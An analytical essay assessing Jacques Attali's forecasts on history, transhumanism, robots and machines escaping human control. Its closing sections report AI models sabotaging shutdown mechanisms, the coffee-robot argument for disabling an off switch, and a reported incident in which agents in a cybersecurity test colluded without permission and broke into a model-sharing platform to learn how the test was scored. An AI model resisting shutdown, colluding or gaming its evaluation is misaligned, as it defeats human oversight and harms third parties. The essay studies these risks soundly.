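# Jacques Attali on transhumanism, humans as artefacts and the future of humanity

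## Who Attali is and how he makes forecasts

Jacques Attali is a French economist and writer who has spent about half a century forecasting the future of states, markets and human bodies. He advised President François Mitterrand from 1981 to 1991 and prepared G7 summits for him. He then became the first head of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public bank that supports the economies of Eastern Europe. He has published more than 80 books, and in many of them he predicts that people will increasingly hand over their functions to manufactured objects and may eventually become such objects themselves. He is therefore part of the debate over transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. Attali trained as an engineer and an economist, but he argues mostly from his reading of history.

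### From old patterns to future ones

Attali applies his method most fully in *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* (2006), published in English in 2009 as *A Brief History of the Future*. He looks for patterns that recur over centuries, treats them as laws, and extends them into the future. In the introduction, he promises to show that history "obeys laws", and that people who know them can predict its course and "channel" it. Nader Elhefnawy (2010), reviewing the book, expected most readers to find this arrogant.

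Attali starts with the widest pattern in history, which in his account is the passage of power from priests to soldiers to merchants. Religion ruled through prehistory, and empires took over from the third millennium BC. In the first millennium BC, the Greeks, Phoenicians and Israelites began to treat getting rich as a respectable aim. What Attali calls the merchant order, the market-led stage of history, grew from this change. He also sees a "single, stubborn, and very particular" direction in the whole sequence, with people putting individual freedom further above every other value each century.

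He then focuses on the merchant order since about 1200. He argues that it has had one leading city at a time, which he calls its core, and that there have been nine.

| Core city | Period | Characteristic technology |
|---|---|---|
| Bruges | 1200–1350 | stern rudder |
| Venice | 1350–1500 | caravel, a light sailing ship |
| Antwerp | 1500–1560 | printing |
| Genoa | 1560–1620 | accounting |
| Amsterdam | 1620–1788 | fluyt, a cheap cargo ship |
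| London | 1788–1890 | steam engine |
| Boston | 1890–1929 | piston engine |
| New York | 1929–1980 | electric motor |
| Los Angeles | since 1980 | microchip |

A core needs a port, a productive hinterland, strong finance and enough openness to outsiders to attract inventive people. It must also use the technology more thoroughly than anyone else, though it need not have invented it. As the NZ Herald noted in its review, a core need not be the richest or most powerful place of its day. Sooner or later a crisis or a war ends its dominance and another city takes its place.

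The successor wins by turning a service into an industrial product. Elhefnawy's example is the frozen meal, which replaces somebody's cooking. A service takes up a person's hours every time, while a factory can mass-produce goods at falling cost. Attali held this view long before 2006, warning in *Millennium* (1991) that an economy with too many banks and similar services adds jobs while its health worsens.

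The table only partly supports the rule. Printing presses did the work of copyists, and small electric motors took over much of the housework. But accounting is itself a service, and the caravel and the fluyt made shipping cheaper without turning it into a product. The rule seems to describe the industrial age much better than the centuries before it.

It matters here because it sets no end point for the process. Caring for the sick and checking that people behave are both services, and in the book insurance companies connect them. An insurer that pays for illness wants to know how its clients live, so it sets norms, charges smokers and drinkers more, and installs systems to watch them. Businesses gather whatever information they can about "employees, clients, suppliers, competitors and risks", and individuals keep checking that they are still acceptable to employers and insurers. Once care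 and surveillance are products, the body is next, and the human being can become an artefact, a manufactured thing for sale.

Attali divides the coming decades into three waves. The chapter titles of *Une brève histoire de l'avenir* call them hyperempire, hyperconflict and hyperdemocracy, translated into English as "planetary empire", "planetary war" and "planetary democracy". He expects American dominance to end around 2035 and a dozen or so regional powers to run the world together for a time, until the market outgrows states. In the hyperempire that follows, private firms supply nearly every service, an elite of "hypernomads" moves wherever its interests lie, and some 3.5 billion people live in misery. Their revolt, together with scarce resources and old quarrels over religion and borders, helps cause the hyperconflict around the middle of the century, which could destroy humanity. If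 humanity survives, civic groups and non-profit enterprises build the hyperdemocracy, a world democracy based on cooperation. Attali is vaguer about how long this last step will take.

### What reviewers made of it

Del Boccio Prosperi (2014), in *Breve storia del futuro, un libro di Jacques Attali*, likens Attali to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century philosopher who also searched the whole past for general principles. She finds Attali's scenarios credible because she thinks much of what they describe has happened before. Roman senators withdrew to their estates as the empire's institutions failed, and she sees a similar retreat in today's private cities.

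Attali argues from repetition, so his forecasts are only as reliable as his account of the past. The South China Morning Post's review of *A Brief History of the Future* criticises him for telling much the same story about medieval Bruges and present-day Los Angeles, and for wrongly giving Amsterdam a sumptuous public life and an alienated working class. The reviewer objects that strict Calvinism condemned display and that the rest of Europe envied the Dutch system of social support. Because Attali has only nine cases, distorting even one to fit the pattern seriously weakens his argument. Elhefnawy calls the story Eurocentric, since historians have gathered considerable evidence that capitalism in East and South Asia stayed dynamic until the end of the eighteenth century. Attali excludes Asia, and with it most of the world's population, from his law of history on the very weak ground that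 Asia set out to free people from their desires while the West set out to let people fulfil theirs.

Attali's figures also need care. Richardson (2007), one of the friendlier critics, calls the book a powerful analysis in *Une brève histoire de l'avenir (A Brief History of the Future)*, but notes that its many numbers come without documentation. Elhefnawy found an error in one of them. Attali claims that the world economy has grown by more than 4 percent a year since 1980, faster than ever before. The more generous measures put growth at about 3 percent, and it was faster between the late 1940s and the early 1970s.

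Attali often writes as if history itself drives people towards the next stage, but history is a record of what people, firms and governments did, and it cannot cause them to act. A law of this kind needs a mechanism at each step, and the book offers little at two of the most important ones. The first is the disappearance of the state. Elhefnawy, drawing on the writer Thomas Frank, argues that market liberalism has in practice captured states and redirected them, and he expects them to stay large and powerful. The second is the final rescue by hyperdemocracy, which Richardson finds "too providential to be pragmatic". Elhefnawy sees no reason to think that civic organisations could defeat both a world market and a world war, and he adds that Attali, who founded a microfinance charity, may overrate their influence.

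Reviewers have criticised Attali's tone. Steven Poole praised the book in *The Guardian* in May 2009 but found its prose "burdened by a habit of self-congratulation", and Publishers Weekly called *A Brief History of the Future* a "clunky futurist fantasy".

Attali's promise to "channel" history's course implies a defence of forecasting, which is that people predict in order to steer. He later wrote a book on the subject, *Peut-on prévoir l'avenir ?* ("Can we predict the future?"). On this reading, the hyperempire and the hyperconflict are warnings, which is a respectable use of a forecast but makes them hard to score, because if the catastrophe never comes, either Attali was wrong or people listened. The reading is also hard to reconcile with his talk of laws, because a course that people can change by reading about it is at most a tendency.

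### How the dated forecasts stand

Some of Attali's predictions include dates and numbers, and Richardson lists several that can now be checked. Attali expected China's economy to pass Japan's by 2015, and it did so in 2010. He expected income per head in China to reach $6,000 by 2025, which happened more than ten years early. He also expected China to produce roughly 15 percent of world output by 2025, and the actual share is about 17 percent. He was right that China's economy would grow and, if anything, underestimated how fast.

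Attali's population forecasts, by contrast, were too high. He predicted that average life expectancy in developed countries would exceed 90 by 2025, but even in Japan it is around 85. He also predicted that people over 65 would make up 45 percent of Japan's population, but they make up about 30 percent. The second error is strange because everyone who would be over 65 in 2025 was already in middle age when he wrote, so he could have caught it by checking an ordinary population table.

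His best-known dated forecast is that American dominance will end "around 2035", when globalised markets and the power of corporations finally defeat the United States, according to a passage reprinted in Time's review of *A Brief History of the Future* (2009). He predicts that the country will stop running the world but remain "the planet's major power", and that no new empire will replace it. He expected a great financial crisis between 2025 and 2030 to help bring this about. The edition that Elhefnawy read has a footnote suggesting that the 2008 crash might have been that crisis, but the rest of the timetable is unchanged.

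Attali returned to the theme of American decline in February 2015. In *When America Falls Asleep*, a column for *L'Express*, he wrote that the decline was speeding up and that American finance was reinventing the madness of subprime mortgages every day. No financial crisis like that of 2008 followed in the next decade. An exhibition book from the Royal Museums of Fine Arts of Belgium (2015), which takes his essay as its starting point, has a milder version, in which China, Europe and others overtake the American share of world output but the United States remains the leading military power for a long time.

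As of December 2026, the crisis Attali dated to 2025–2030 has not arrived, though that period has not ended. Talk of American decline is common. An essay on Common Dreams cites the columnist Christopher Caldwell, who in May 2026 compared the United States with Britain after the Second World War, overcommitted and losing its industry. Phenomenal World's *American Power* (2026) describes a "waning hegemon" that is hastening the end of its own era, yet proves with every new shock that it alone can directly reshape the world.

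Both halves of that description fit Attali's wording, which is part of the problem, because a forecast that America will lose its dominance but remain the major power is compatible with a great many outcomes. Richardson noticed this in 2007, when he asked whether the book foresaw a strong and leading America or one that would go the way of earlier empires. Attali's mechanism, in which markets and corporations defeat the American state, is easier to test, and so far it looks wrong. The Phenomenal World editors instead list "world-bending economic war" among the signs of American strength, which treats markets as a tool of the American government. So far, Elhefnawy's view of the state has held up better than Attali's.

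Attali's forecasts are more reliable about the direction of change than about its timing, and his explanations of why change happens are the least reliable. The same caution applies to his forecasts about the human body as to those about empires.

### Where the word "transhumanism" comes from

Dounot (2020), in *Les origines idéologiques du transhumanisme*, traces the word "transhumanism" to a French engineer, Jean Coutrot, who presented a "précis de transhumanisme" at a meeting in Pontigny in May 1939. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, also places the word at that meeting. Many accounts instead credit the biologist Julian Huxley with inventing it. Coutrot reasoned that humans had transformed their surroundings and could now use their new powers on themselves to speed up their evolution towards "superior human types".

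Huxley used the term "transhumanism" in a lecture in 1951 and in print in 1957 to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030, gave it a more radical meaning in the 1970s, when he proposed to "de-animalise" people by replacing their organs with implants that feel no pain. Science fiction and the first academic studies spread the present sense of the word in the 1990s.

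Dounot is reliable on the word "transhumanism" but hostile to the movement. He defines transhumanism as a powerful antihumanism and arranges its supposed sources, from the belief in progress to eugenics, so that their initials spell *peste*, the French word for plague. Transhumanists themselves say their movement descends from the Enlightenment.

French thinkers were arguing about humans and machines before Attali wrote about prostheses. Moatti describes a line of forecasters among the state's mining engineers who expected computing to relieve people of much of their work. Their public face in the 1960s was the railway chief Louis Armand. The philosopher Henri Lefebvre opposed them with his idea of the "cybernanthrope", a person who admires machines, deplores human weakness, and lives by norms that come from outside. Attali studied at the same engineering schools as Armand, the École polytechnique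 and the École des mines, but the insured citizen he describes, who constantly checks that he still conforms, looks much more like Lefebvre's cybernanthrope.

Attali's term "transhumans" can mislead, because in *A Brief History of the Future* it refers to the altruists who lead the way to hyperdemocracy, and they need no implants. Elhefnawy reports that Attali feels "great revulsion" at the prospect of a posthuman life made possible by genetic engineering, cloning and the transfer of a mind into a new body.

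## How humans could become artefacts

Attali makes two claims about humans and artefacts, and he seldom separates them. The first is that manufactured objects will replace people at work, in war and in caring for the sick. The second is that people will themselves become manufactured objects, designed, produced and sold. A robot that takes over a cashier's job supports only the first claim, because the cashier remains as human as before. A cloned labourer would support the second, even if no robots existed. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns replacement, but the manufacture of people alarms Attali most.

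### The argument step by step

Attali never lays the argument out formally, but a fair reconstruction has four lines:

1. People keep moving functions from their bodies to objects.
2. Firms turn each of these functions into a product.
3. People want to escape death, so they accept such products for their own bodies.
4. The person therefore becomes a product.

Attali develops the first line most fully in "The robotization of life", a column he published on his website in 2026. It opens with swarms of Ukrainian drones that neutralised Russian infantry units in the spring of that year without any Ukrainian soldier risking his life. He treats the drones as the latest step in a process several thousand years old, which he calls artificialisation. A stick became a lever and a carved stone became a knife. The watermill replaced the slave who ground the grain, and the steam engine gave rise to industry.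 From the Neolithic onwards, farmers also created plants and animals that "would never have existed without them", which he calls artefacts in the essay. In the "third wave", which he says is beginning now, AI replaces the brain and robotics replaces the body.

Attali gives a number only to this last wave. The other two are presumably tools and farming, but he says these overlapped for thousands of years, so the word "wave" suggests a neater sequence than he describes.

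The second line is much older and goes back to *L'Ordre cannibale* ("The cannibal order"), a book on medicine that came out in autumn 1979, according to the journalist Michel Salomon, who interviewed Attali about it. Salomon (1981) published the interview in *L'avenir de la vie*, and it now circulates on partisan websites. One has page-numbered French excerpts, and another, *True interview with French socialist Jacques Attali* (2021), has a much fuller English translation. The two agree in substance where they overlap, but neither is reliable for exact wording. Invented quotations also circulate. Libération's fact-checkers, whom Snopes cites in *Did Jacques Attali Encourage Pandemic-Driven Euthanasia?*, found only two genuine sentences in a viral text of 2017, and these did not include its call to reduce the world's population.

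Attali became interested in medicine because of its cost. He told Salomon that health care keeps getting more expensive relative to factory goods, and that this helps cause economic crises. (Economists call the rise in relative cost Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.) Attali expected industry to solve the problem by having the doctor's job done by prostheses, artificial parts that replace or supplement a function of the body. Because a prosthesis copies an organ or its function, anyone who buys one is consuming a copy of the human body, which is why the title mentions cannibals.

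Attali expected the change to come in three overlapping phases. Health systems would begin by monitoring their spending, which would lead them to monitor behaviour and define a "life profile" that keeps costs down. People would then get devices to check themselves against the profile. Prostheses would come last, and his example was a pill coupled to a microcomputer that releases substances into the body at regular intervals. People would use all of this voluntarily because they would want to be normal. His 2006 book, with its insurers and self-monitoring citizens, reworks an idea he had held for more than 25 years.

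The third line, the wish to escape death, was much less important in 1981. Attali then thought that industrial society had lost interest in longer lives, since people over 60 or 65 cost more than they produce. He thought the idea was still driven by ageing rulers who wanted to last and by firms that could sell to old people if pensions gave those people enough money. As a socialist, he opposed life extension and asked what use it was to live to 100 if the extra 20 years were spent under dictatorship. By October 2017, he was describing immortality as one of humanity's oldest dreams, according to *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017), Digital Watch's report on his lecture at that year's Latsis Prize ceremony.

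The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. Someone who buys an artificial hip, then a heart valve, then a hearing aid owns more products but has not become a product. Attali needs a further step, and he has offered two.

In 1981, Attali relied on procreation to get from replacing human parts to manufacturing whole people. He saw no reason why the production of children should stay outside the market for ever, and he imagined wombs for rent and parents buying a child as they would buy peanuts or a television set. This does explain how humans could become artefacts, because a firm that produces the whole person has no need to replace the parts one by one. In 2026, he relies on the brain instead. If AI takes over thinking, people will have handed over the function they most identify with. But this argument only establishes replacement, because a machine that thinks in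 somebody's place has not manufactured that person.

*Une brève histoire de l'avenir* presents a single progression in which self-surveillance leads to self-repair, and repair leads to cloning and to human beings made to order as artefacts. But a patient buys a repair for his own body because he is afraid of dying, while a clone or a designed child is ordered by someone else. Fear of death does not explain why anyone would place such an order, except in the unusual case of people who hope to live on through their own copy.

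### Four test cases

Attali uses at least three tests for what has become an artefact or a product, and they give different results. The crops and livestock in the 2026 essay qualify because they would not exist without human technique. The made-to-order human he described in 2006 qualifies because somebody chose its features. The new genetic commodity he foresaw in the 1981 interview, "copies of men sold to men", qualifies because it is sold.

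| Case | Exists only through human technique? | Did somebody else choose its features? | Could somebody sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a pacemaker | No | No | Only the device |
| Child from an edited embryo | Yes, through IVF | In part | Only the editing, under present law |
| Human clone | Yes | Yes, by choosing whom to copy | Only if the law allowed it |
| Mind copied to a machine | Yes | No, if the copy is faithful | Yes, like other software, unless the law forbade it |

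In 1981, Attali cited the pacemaker to show that devices already controlled parts of the body. A pacemaker is certainly an artefact, but its wearer does not count as one under any of the tests.

Whether an edited embryo is an artefact depends on the test used. If it is enough to exist only through human technique, every child conceived by IVF is also an artefact, which is surely too broad. If the test is design, the answer depends on the edit. Correcting one disease-causing variant leaves the rest of the genome to chance, so the resulting child is an artefact only to a tiny degree. Attali does not say how much design would make a person an artefact.

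A clone is the clearest example of an artefact in Attali's sense. The problem with a clone is that somebody ordered it for a purpose. Copying cannot be the problem, because identical twins are genetic copies of each other and nobody finds them sinister.

The copied mind is the strangest of the four. Its carrier would be entirely manufactured, but its memories and character would be those of a person nobody designed. Philosophers have also long questioned whether such a copy would be the same person. If the procedure leaves the original alive, the original and the copy would both exist, and the original would still eventually die.

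Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group of anti-technology writers, draws the line much earlier. In *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme*, the group argues that a made-to-measure body with à la carte functions is already "un artefact" and turns its owner into the object of its makers. That is plausible for an implant whose manufacturer can change its software or stop supporting it, but much less so for an artificial hip.

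So the word "artefact" does not mark a real boundary between kinds of body. There is a real boundary between people who control what happens to their bodies and people who do not, but it has little to do with manufacture. Slave traders sold human beings for thousands of years before anyone could manufacture body parts such as artificial hearts, and nobody owns the people who have those hearts today. Attali's warning about hybrids "used as slaves" is horrifying mostly because the hybrids would be enslaved.

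### For or against transhumanism

Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020) describes transhumanism as a programme to use technology to change our own constitution as well as the world around us. A later publication from the same French think tank (Institut Diderot, 2023) distinguishes this from posthumanism, the hope that enough improvement will eventually create another species, or something that is not even alive, to replace us. Attali's warnings apply much more to posthumanism than to the wish for improvements such as a stronger heart.

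Attali's predictions were warnings, at least originally. He told Salomon that the world he was describing would be so dreadful that it would mean the death of man, and that his theory would be useful only if that future did not happen. The French excerpts that circulate online leave out both statements, which makes him seem to be promoting that future. He saw three possible attitudes to medicine. People could keep it as it was, accept prostheses and share them more equally, or come to terms with death and try to make life as free as possible. He thought only the last was truly human.

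The 2017 lecture is hard to reconcile with this. According to Digital Watch's report, Attali asked whether humanity should ban AI before it is too late, then raised the prospect of immortality. He argued that we can maximise our chances of achieving it by transferring our consciousness to machines. He linked this to his foundation's work for future generations, who can only benefit if the species survives. Eleven years earlier, as Elhefnawy read him, transferring a mind into a new body was among the things that revolted him.

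Attali may object to immortality as a product for rich individuals but welcome it as insurance for the species. However, a mind in a machine meets at least one of his own criteria for an artefact, so humanity would survive by becoming what he had warned against. He may also have been listing a possible benefit without recommending it, and a short summary by someone else is not enough to tell. The warning is the more consistent of his two positions, since he gave it in both 1981 and 2006, and in his 2026 essay he is pessimistic about where robotisation leads.

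Transhumanists have a good answer to part of the worry that humans could become artefacts. Marc Roux, president of the French transhumanist association, speaks of a "chosen evolution" in place of the "suffered evolution" of animals and plants, in a remark that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote to attack him. An adult who freely decides to have a better heart or memory is using the autonomy that an artefact lacks, and may end up with more of it.

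The answer fails for embryos and clones, who have no say. Attali's 1981 remarks about prevention also weaken it for adults. If employers and insurers reward people who conform, most will conform, and it becomes difficult to say how freely they chose to.

Roux also calls transhumanism a continuation of something that began in the Renaissance at the latest, and Attali tells nearly the same story. Pièces et main d'œuvre ridicule this argument, parodying it as the claim that peasants have been creating genetically modified organisms since the Neolithic and that you already wear glasses. Attali's 2026 essay does go from Neolithic farming to genetically modified seeds within two sentences, though this development worries him more than it worries Roux.

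Pièces et main d'œuvre counts Attali among technology's advocates. Its *Dans l'homme, tout est bon* opens with an ironic dedication that names him among friends who fight "pour le Progrès". The list also includes the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the philosopher Alain Badiou and Alexandre Moatti, the historian of the word "transhuman", so it is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. Still, the group's criticism has some merit, because a writer who presents a development as a law of history makes resistance look pointless, even when he calls for it.

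### Genes and implants

In 1981 Attali expected genetic engineering to be as ordinary as the internal combustion engine within 20 years. It was far from that ordinary in 2001, and few people today use it in any way they would notice. He was more accurate about the form new body parts would take. He told Salomon that the prostheses he foresaw were not mechanical, and that cell engineering, genetic engineering and cloning would supply regenerated organs to replace failing ones.

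A recent example is the "living artificial skin" that the French laboratory Urgo and its partners announced on 20 November 2026, as reported in Gènéthique's *Une « peau artificielle vivante » « prête à greffer »* (2026). They grew it from iPS cells, which are adult cells returned to a state from which they can become almost any tissue. The partners call it ready to graft, but this is an announcement, not yet a result in patients. Skin is also much simpler to grow than a liver, and getting this far has taken 45 years. A patient who receives such skin has had a repair, like someone with a pacemaker.

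Editing embryos would come closer to manufacturing people. According to Atlantico's *Bébés à la carte* (2026), recent studies on modifying human embryos have reopened the debate about where medicine ends and the "optimised child" begins. But embryo research is far from the market in children that Attali described.

The biologist Thomas Heams (2026) argues in *L'IA, l'ingénierie du vivant et le réel prophétique* that molecular biology has relied on promises it never kept, from the sequencing of the genome to synthetic biology, with each new promise replacing the last and attracting attention and money. "Never" is too strong if the skin works, but the description comes close to fitting Attali's own forecasts. In *Avec un milliard de robots humanoïdes en service en 2030* (2026), a column that Charlotte Meyer posted on his website on 4 December, he predicts that by 2050 "métahumains" will probably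 be on sale as workers, servants and slaves. They are very nearly the genetic commodity of his 1981 forecast, which was to come from a technique he expected to be commonplace by about 2001. He does not say whether these metahumans will be bred or built, so it is unclear whether he is predicting manufactured people or just better robots.

The same column contains a milder forecast, that people will be able to repair themselves with their own stored stem cells. This forecast is consistent with the work on skin.

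Attali points to brain implants that already restore speech or movement to paralysed patients. He expects the same technology to let people play sport with a virtual coach or take part in the re-enactment of a historical event, all by thought. In medical use, the implant is a prosthesis that restores a lost ability and gives the patient more control than before. The extension to entertainment is Attali's own extrapolation. Wanting to play a game is a much weaker reason to accept brain surgery than being paralysed, so this use depends largely on whether interfaces that need no surgery become good enough.

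### Robots

The claim about replacement has much more support, including one of Attali's best forecasts, which concerned psychiatry. He told Salomon that computers would one day conduct psychoanalytic dialogues with the mentally ill. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had already imitated a therapist in 1966, but Attali saw that cost would drive the use of such programs. In the 2026 essay he reported that AI applications give psychological support to millions of people who have no access to a human therapist.

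His figures for robots are much less accurate. He writes that by 2025 "more than a million industrial robots had been installed", mostly in China, Japan and Korea. *Robots are questions as well as answers* (Mulgan, 2026) puts the number at work at more than four million, about four times Attali's figure, so he understates his own case. He then calls these machines humanoid, though most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor.

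By December Attali had erred in the other direction, with a column predicting a billion humanoid robots in service as early as 2030, including 300 million in China and 80 million in the United States. Manufacturers would have to build well over 200 times the world's present stock of industrial robots in about four years. Even Elon Musk, who sells humanoids, expects it to take a decade to reach a billion, as Martínez Arévalo (2026) reports in *¿Y los humanos для qué?*. Morgan Stanley predicts nearly a billion by 2050, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky in *Будет ли на Земле 1 миллиард роботов-гуманоидов к 2050 году*. He adds that roboticists are even more sceptical, because teaching a machine to act in an unpredictable physical world has proved much harder than teaching it to talk. Attali may have misdated a forecast for 2050.

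Mulgan sees a "gaping gap" between the promise of robots and what they do, and notes that most of his readers probably do not own one. But he also lists robots' activities in the news that August, from surgery to obstacle courses at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, and says that China accounts for more than half of the new robots now being installed. Attali's forecast that by 2050 robots will be able to do at least two-thirds of what humans can do today is much easier to believe than his forecast of a billion humanoids by 2030.

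## How machines could escape human control

None of the robots in these forecasts has to disobey anyone. But Attali also thinks that people could lose control of machines, and between 2006 and 2026 he described four ways it might happen:

1. A machine that learns becomes conscious, wants to survive, and kills people to avoid being switched off.
2. An AI designs new molecules or genomes and robots make them, with no person in between.
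3. Robots build, reprogram and redesign other robots until people have no part in the process.
4. The combined intelligence of humanity gives rise to a "hyperintelligence" that acts in its own interests.

These come from separate texts and do not depend on one another. Only the conscious machine has a motive for harming people.

### Machines that resist being switched off

According to Digital Watch, Attali argued in his Geneva lecture of October 2017 that AI will one day gain consciousness because it can learn. Military robots might then start making their own decisions in wartime, or turn on people and "kill to avoid being 'killed'".

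Both steps are weak. A spam filter learns from the messages its owner deletes, but nobody thinks it is becoming conscious. Being conscious also does not imply a wish to survive. Animals have that wish because those that lacked it left few descendants, and machines do not have this evolutionary history. Others besides Attali have linked the danger to consciousness. The philosopher Gaspard Koenig writes that the signatories of the 2023 petition for a moratorium on AI development mainly feared a conscious AI that could break free of its creators and eventually destroy all life on Earth.

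But a machine does not have to be conscious, or want to live, to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal would give it a reason to resist. Stuart Russell, who signed the petition, uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time when nobody interferes, but there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If it can disable its off switch first, the chance goes back up to 90 percent. A robot that picks the plan most likely to produce coffee will therefore disable the switch.

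The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure malaria or win at chess. It fails for a few goals, such as a machine switching itself off at six o'clock, and it matters only if the machine can plan, knows about its off switch and can reach it.

Some AI models already behave a little like this. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a similar experiment and put the behaviour down mostly to confusion about which instruction mattered most. The resistance disappeared once they told the models that shutdown took priority. The models were hardly showing a survival instinct, but Russell's robot doesn't need one to resist shutdown.

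Omohundro's argument weakens Attali's explanation but strengthens his warning, because the danger begins as soon as machines plan well enough, whether or not they are conscious. Machines may never become conscious, but proof that they feel nothing would not make them safe. Resisting shutdown need not lead to killing, though. A machine would kill only if violence served its goal better than hiding or copying itself.

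Attali came close to this argument in *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain* (2017), an interview with the University of Geneva's magazine Campus from around the time of the lecture. He imagined a machine concluding that it had to destroy nature to serve humanity, which would indirectly doom us. This is a better account of the danger than the one in his lecture, because the machine is pursuing a goal that people gave it rather than its own survival.

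### Organisms made without people

In an undated essay on his website, probably from 2023 or later, Attali compares AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or to destroy. The comparison does not fit the worst danger he describes, because a hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up. He fears that AIs that can design new molecules or genetic changes will be connected to robots that can make them. Together they would produce living things that mix animal, plant and human cells, "without moral barriers, without conscience".

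In a laboratory, people normally design something, make it, test it and use the results to improve the design. If machines do all four steps, no person can refuse to carry one out. Harm could result even if the machines don't intend any. A mistake could be very hard to undo, since an organism that escapes can reproduce.

Machines can now do part of the design. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their Evo models learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team tested about 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus they were based on, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to that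 virus.

People still did most of the work. They chose the template, a well-studied virus with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA, and trained the models further on its relatives. They set the criteria for choosing which designs to make, then assembled the DNA, put it into bacteria and measured what grew. Evo's developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. The human genome is more than half a million times as long as the template, so the hybrid beings in Attali's essay remain a very long way off. But a dangerous virus would not need a long genome, so his warning is more realistic for viruses than for the hybrid beings he uses as an example.

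Machines can also do some of the laboratory work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that spent 17 days making inorganic powders, with software proposing and revising the recipes. Other chemists disputed that any of the materials were new. Still, both parts of Attali's coupling exist in some form, but people would have to decide to combine them for living things and to stop checking the results.

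### Robots that design robots

Jacques Attali makes his most far-reaching predictions about automation in his 2026 essay on robotisation. He writes that robotic complexes in China already produce robots continuously with nobody in the workshop, and that AI systems can improve other AI systems. He expects that robots will next reprogram themselves and create new kinds of robot on principles "their human creators could never have imagined".

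Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run a factory where robots build other robots, at times for as long as 30 days without supervision. Nobody has lost control of it, because the robots copy a design that Fanuc's engineers made. The important step is from copying a design to improving it, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) accordingly includes a system's ability to improve its own architecture in its definition of "ultraintelligence".

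AI companies publish the best evidence on how close this is. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

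People still hand the agents these tasks, and OpenAI estimates that the agents fail at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour ones. The chance of failure also grows over a long project. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and each has a 46 percent chance of success, the whole project succeeds about once in 2,400 attempts. At 90 percent per task, it would succeed about once in three. This is only an illustration, since agents can retry and correct their mistakes, but it shows how AI research could depend on people for years and then quickly stop depending on them. Attali is right about the direction, but "without human intervention at any stage" is still a forecast.

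Attali seems unsure of this himself. In the column Meyer posted in December, he says engineers and technicians will have to design, build, train and maintain the machines, and people will still be needed to spot faint signals of change and set strategy. He also lists what the robots will require, including abundant energy, data centres, rare earths, lithium, chips and factories for motors. A robot population that could do without people would also have to provide all of that, which is much harder than writing better software.

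A machine that redesigns itself could still do what people ask. Self-improvement makes it more powerful, and it becomes dangerous if its goals also differ from those of the people around it.

Attali's 2026 essay also describes a future in which humanity loses control even though the machines never disobey. Machines do more and more of the work, people live like the idle aristocrats of past centuries, and "the future will no longer belong to humanity". Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*. States and firms look after people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If machines supply these instead, states and firms have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. This seems at least as plausible as a robot revolt, and it fits Attali's account of the market better because each step supplies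 something that somebody wants to buy.

### The hyperintelligence

The oldest of the four scenarios appears on page 273 of the 2009 English edition of *A Brief History of the Future*, in a passage quoted by the blogger Winton Bates. Attali expects collective intelligences to merge into a "universal intelligence" that has a shared memory and can devise machines to defend the common good on its behalf. He thinks this may produce an intelligence that belongs to the species as a whole, a "hyperintelligence that will act in its own interests".

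The hyperintelligence grows out of humanity and is not itself a computer, though machines serve it. It belongs to the hopeful part of the book, where a world democracy has replaced the market and war. Bates worries that it could turn out to be "the ultimate Leviathan of big government", and the phrase "its own interests" gives him some reason to. Nobody has lost control if the phrase simply means the interests of human beings, but it could also mean the interests of the species as something separate, for which the hyperintelligence might sacrifice a great many living people. *On visions of a good future for humanity* asks under what conditions people could come to believe that a superintelligence would act for their good, and the quoted passage does not answer that question.

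It also does not explain how a collective would acquire interests. Condorcet, to whom one reviewer compared Attali, showed that this is difficult because a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three people rank three policies as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Institutions can avoid this problem with voting rules or by giving someone the last word, but then the result depends on who wrote the rules.

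Attali later described a collective of machines that escapes control, and this version has much better support. Attali (2023), in *Chat GPT 25*, a column for the newspaper *Les Echos*, predicted that AI systems would act on their own initiative and might band together against humans. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an attack from the previous month, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been in contact without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main motive was to find out how the test was scored. That is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than to a machine afraid of dying.

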